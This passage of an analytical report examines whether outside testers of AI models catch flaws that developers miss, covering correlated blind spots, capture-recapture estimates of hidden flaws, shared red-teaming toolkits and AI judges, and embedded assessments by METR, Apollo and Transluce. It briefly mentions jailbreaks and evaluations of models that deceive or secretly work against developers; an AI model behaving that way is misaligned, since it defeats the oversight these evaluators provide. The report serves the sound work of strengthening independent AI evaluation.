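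It is harder to show that insiders miss the same flaws, but they probably do, because the field is small. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also works with the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. If nobody at METR thinks of a particular kind of failure, the assessments of all five companies could omit it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges concludes that METR isn't meaningfully independent, since an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Even if everyone is honest, these ties can lead to shared blind spots, because people who discuss the same worries every day tend to design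 similar tests.

Official testers can also miss a flaw because they never get to test the model. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

### Whether separate work produces different mistakes

The premise that outside researchers and developers miss different flaws is the most important and the least certain. Engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the output that most versions produced. They similarly assumed that the versions would fail on different inputs.

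In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working from the same specification without collaborating, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Six versions never failed in a million test cases, and the others succeeded in more than 99% of them. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 cases, roughly ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. In two of those cases, eight failed at once. Later analysis showed that some students had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

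Knight and Leveson studied students making errors, whereas outsiders testing a chatbot are looking for them. The outsiders also have no common specification, so they ought to be more varied than the students were. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to assume that people think differently just because they have never spoken to each other.

Research on software vulnerabilities is more encouraging. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in 2017, from more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, that 15% to 20% are found independently by at least two people within a year. Ablon and Bogart of RAND, a research organisation, put the figure at about 5.7% a year for a private collection of secret vulnerabilities. Overlap this low suggests that searchers mostly find different flaws, but that could be because software has so many flaws, and so few people looking, that even searchers with identical habits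 would rarely find the same one.

Larger crowds help find bugs mainly by bringing in new people. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 bug bounty programmes in 2017 and found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme falls quickly. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to move to new programmes, where the easy bugs remain.

A 2023 study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers by Atefi and colleagues comes closest to testing the premise directly. They found significant differences between the types of vulnerability that internal teams discovered and those that outside hunters reported, which supports the case for outsiders. But both groups' findings also differed from the vulnerabilities that attackers exploited, so adding outsiders didn't cover everything that mattered.

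No published study appears to have compared the individual flaws that a developer's own team and outsiders working independently found in the same AI model. A company could run such a study cheaply by leaving a model version unchanged for a month, keeping the two groups apart, and asking an outside judge to identify which flaws both groups reported.

### How much a shared blind spot costs

If 20 testers work independently and each catches 10% of a model's flaws, each has a 90% chance of missing a given flaw. The chance that all 20 miss it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so together they catch about 88% of the flaws.

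Suppose 20 testers all miss the same 30% of flaws, perhaps because they all test in English, and each independently catches 10% of the rest. Together they find 88% of the other 70%, or about 61% of all the flaws. Adding more testers of the same kind would never raise the total above 70%.

Part of that drop occurs because each tester now catches only 7% of all the flaws. Twenty testers who each caught 7% but shared no blind spot would together catch about 77%, so the blind spot accounts for about 15 percentage points of the drop.

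By the same arithmetic, recruiting a 21st tester like the others would add less than one percentage point to the share of flaws found. A tester like Grace, the student in Nairobi who tests in Swahili, would add three points by catching just 10% of the hidden flaws, even if she found nothing else. In this example, being an outsider is an advantage only if the outsider also tests differently.

### Estimating what nobody found

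Nobody knows how many flaws are hidden, but the overlap between the flaws two groups find can help estimate the number. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, return them to the lake and count how many marked fish are in the next catch.

Suppose one group finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The larger group found 12 of the smaller group's 30 flaws, or 40%. If its 40 flaws are also 40% of all the flaws, there are 100 in total. The groups have found 58 different flaws between them, so an estimated 42 remain undiscovered.

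This calculation assumes that a flaw one group finds is no more likely than any other to be on the second group's list. If the groups share habits, that assumption fails and the estimate is too low. Suppose the model has 200 flaws, but both groups look only at short English conversations, which contain 100 of them. They could still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common, and estimate a total of 100. They would think 42 flaws remained when the true number was 142.

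Groups that deliberately divide the work cause the opposite error. If they had only three flaws in common, the estimate would jump to 400.

AI flaws are also hard to match because different prompts can expose the same flaw. The estimate would fall to 60 if a lenient judge counted 20 matches between the lists, and rise to 200 if a strict judge counted six. A company that publishes such an estimate should also publish its matching rule, and should treat the estimate as a minimum if the groups had similar training or tools.

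### Shared tools and AI testers

Outside testers who work separately may still run the same tests. Free toolkits such as garak, which Nvidia maintains, and Microsoft's PyRIT come with ready-made attacks. HarmBench, a benchmark from 2024, supplies 510 harmful behaviours to try to elicit. Developers can run all of these too, so a tester who relies on them is likely to find what the company has already found. Ten papers that reach the same result using the same benchmark also provide much less than ten times the evidence of one.

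Benchmarks are still useful for comparison. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said inconsistent methods make results difficult to compare. A common test is the right way to learn whether one model refuses more often than another, or whether an update helped, but a poor way to discover problems its designers didn't think of.

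AI models that write test prompts and grade the answers may be a larger source of overlap. If a company and an outsider use the same model as a judge, both will miss a harmful answer that the model wrongly rates as safe. Using a rival company's model may help less than expected. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Those models are now old, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that better AI judges will catch each other's mistakes.

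Outside researchers can limit the problem by having people grade a random sample of answers. This costs more, and it works only if the graders know the subject and the language.

### Four kinds of independence

Even a tester with an original method may lack the access to use it or the freedom to publish the results. It helps to separate four kinds of independence:

- **Money:** the tester's income doesn't depend on the company or on what the test finds.
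- **Access:** the company can't choose the tester or control what the tester sees.
- **Publication:** the company can't block, delay or edit the findings.
- **Method:** the tester chooses the questions, tools and standards, and doesn't simply copy them from the company or other testers.

| Tester | Money | Access | Publication | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic with no tie to the company | University or grant | Ordinary account, which the company can close | Academic decides, at some legal risk | Own choice |
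| Bounty hunter under a confidentiality agreement | Company pays for success | Company approves the applicant | Company decides | Own technique, company's target |
| METR at Anthropic | Raises its own funds, but AI companies supply model access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Own conclusions, with compulsory redactions | Own choice |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI approves staff and requests | Own conclusions, with redactions and a ban on some results | Own choice within an agreed subject |

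The academic is the most independent of the four but sees the least, so Grace can't find out what the company already knew about a dangerous answer. The bounty hunter may have a method that nobody at the company would have thought of, but under a nondisclosure agreement as broad as those for OpenAI's biology bounties, the public benefits only if the company fixes the flaw.

### METR inside Anthropic

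Embedded assessors work inside a company without being its employees, and give up some control over publication in return for much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR employees got company equipment, office space and internal tools. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information. Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls within a category, so the limit on redactions is less firm than it appears.

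Three weeks later, METR produced *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under this arrangement, on how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

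METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers still can't check how METR reached its conclusions about the acceleration, so they have to trust its judgment. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader with different habits would be most useful for such ambiguous evidence. Anthropic could allow this and still protect its secrets by showing the same unredacted material to another assessor with no ties to METR.

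Redactions haven't always mattered so much. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that the redactions to METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 didn't affect its conclusions or tone. The difference probably comes from the deeper access, because the more an assessor sees, the more of its evidence a company will want to keep secret. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026).

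Newer assessors have less freedom than METR. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported that Anthropic keeps a right to review and approve reports from firms it hasn't worked with before. Anthropic also pays one of its assessors, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right, because an assessor that needs its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient.

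### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November 2026. OpenAI can redact confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but the terms give them much narrower access.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is examining OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would have six weeks of access from early December and would publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so a warning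 about an internal model could reach people able to act on it without reaching the public.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, has a team of six embedded at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the pilot's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

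Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that staff "help you find your blind spots". She also complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work.

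By early December, Apollo was saying its access was too narrow for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo's freedom to complain is valuable because readers will know that a clean result doesn't prove the rest of the training was sound.

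METR's assessment at OpenAI initially covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some lessons, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire's work may make the models safer without giving the public much independent evidence about them.

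OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes assessments in which outside teams use their own methods. This makes their methods independent, but a team allowed to investigate only one training run can't follow up evidence that points to another.

Companies have also discussed barring assessors embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, to prevent leaks. This would make it harder to compare companies. METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The rule might also have the unintended benefit of making companies use different assessors, with different blind spots.

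### Pooling reports without pooling methods

Uncoordinated testing is wasteful because each false report takes up time that somebody could have spent fixing a real flaw. Facebook's bug bounty received 13,233 submissions in 2015, and only 526 were valid. AI tools have since made it easier to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after the share of genuine reports fell below 5%.

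Nobody assigns outside researchers dull work, such as checking after every update that a chatbot still gives the right dose of a common medicine. This work won't make a tester famous, as finding a new jailbreak can. Official testers and company staff can do it because they are paid to.

Full coordination would solve these problems but could make everyone test in the same way. It would be better to pool reports while letting testers choose their own methods. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard reports for AI flaws and a shared system for sending them to every affected company. Such a system could merge duplicate reports, and a public list of the subjects and languages already tested would show newcomers what is missing. Funders could then pay for tedious checks that no one has volunteered to do.

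Testers should keep their prompts and early guesses to themselves until they have finished testing, so that they don't influence one another. Each report should record the model version, the number of attempts (including failures), and any toolkit or AI judge the tester used. Readers could tell from this whether 20 reports of the same flaw came from 20 different methods or from one popular toolkit.
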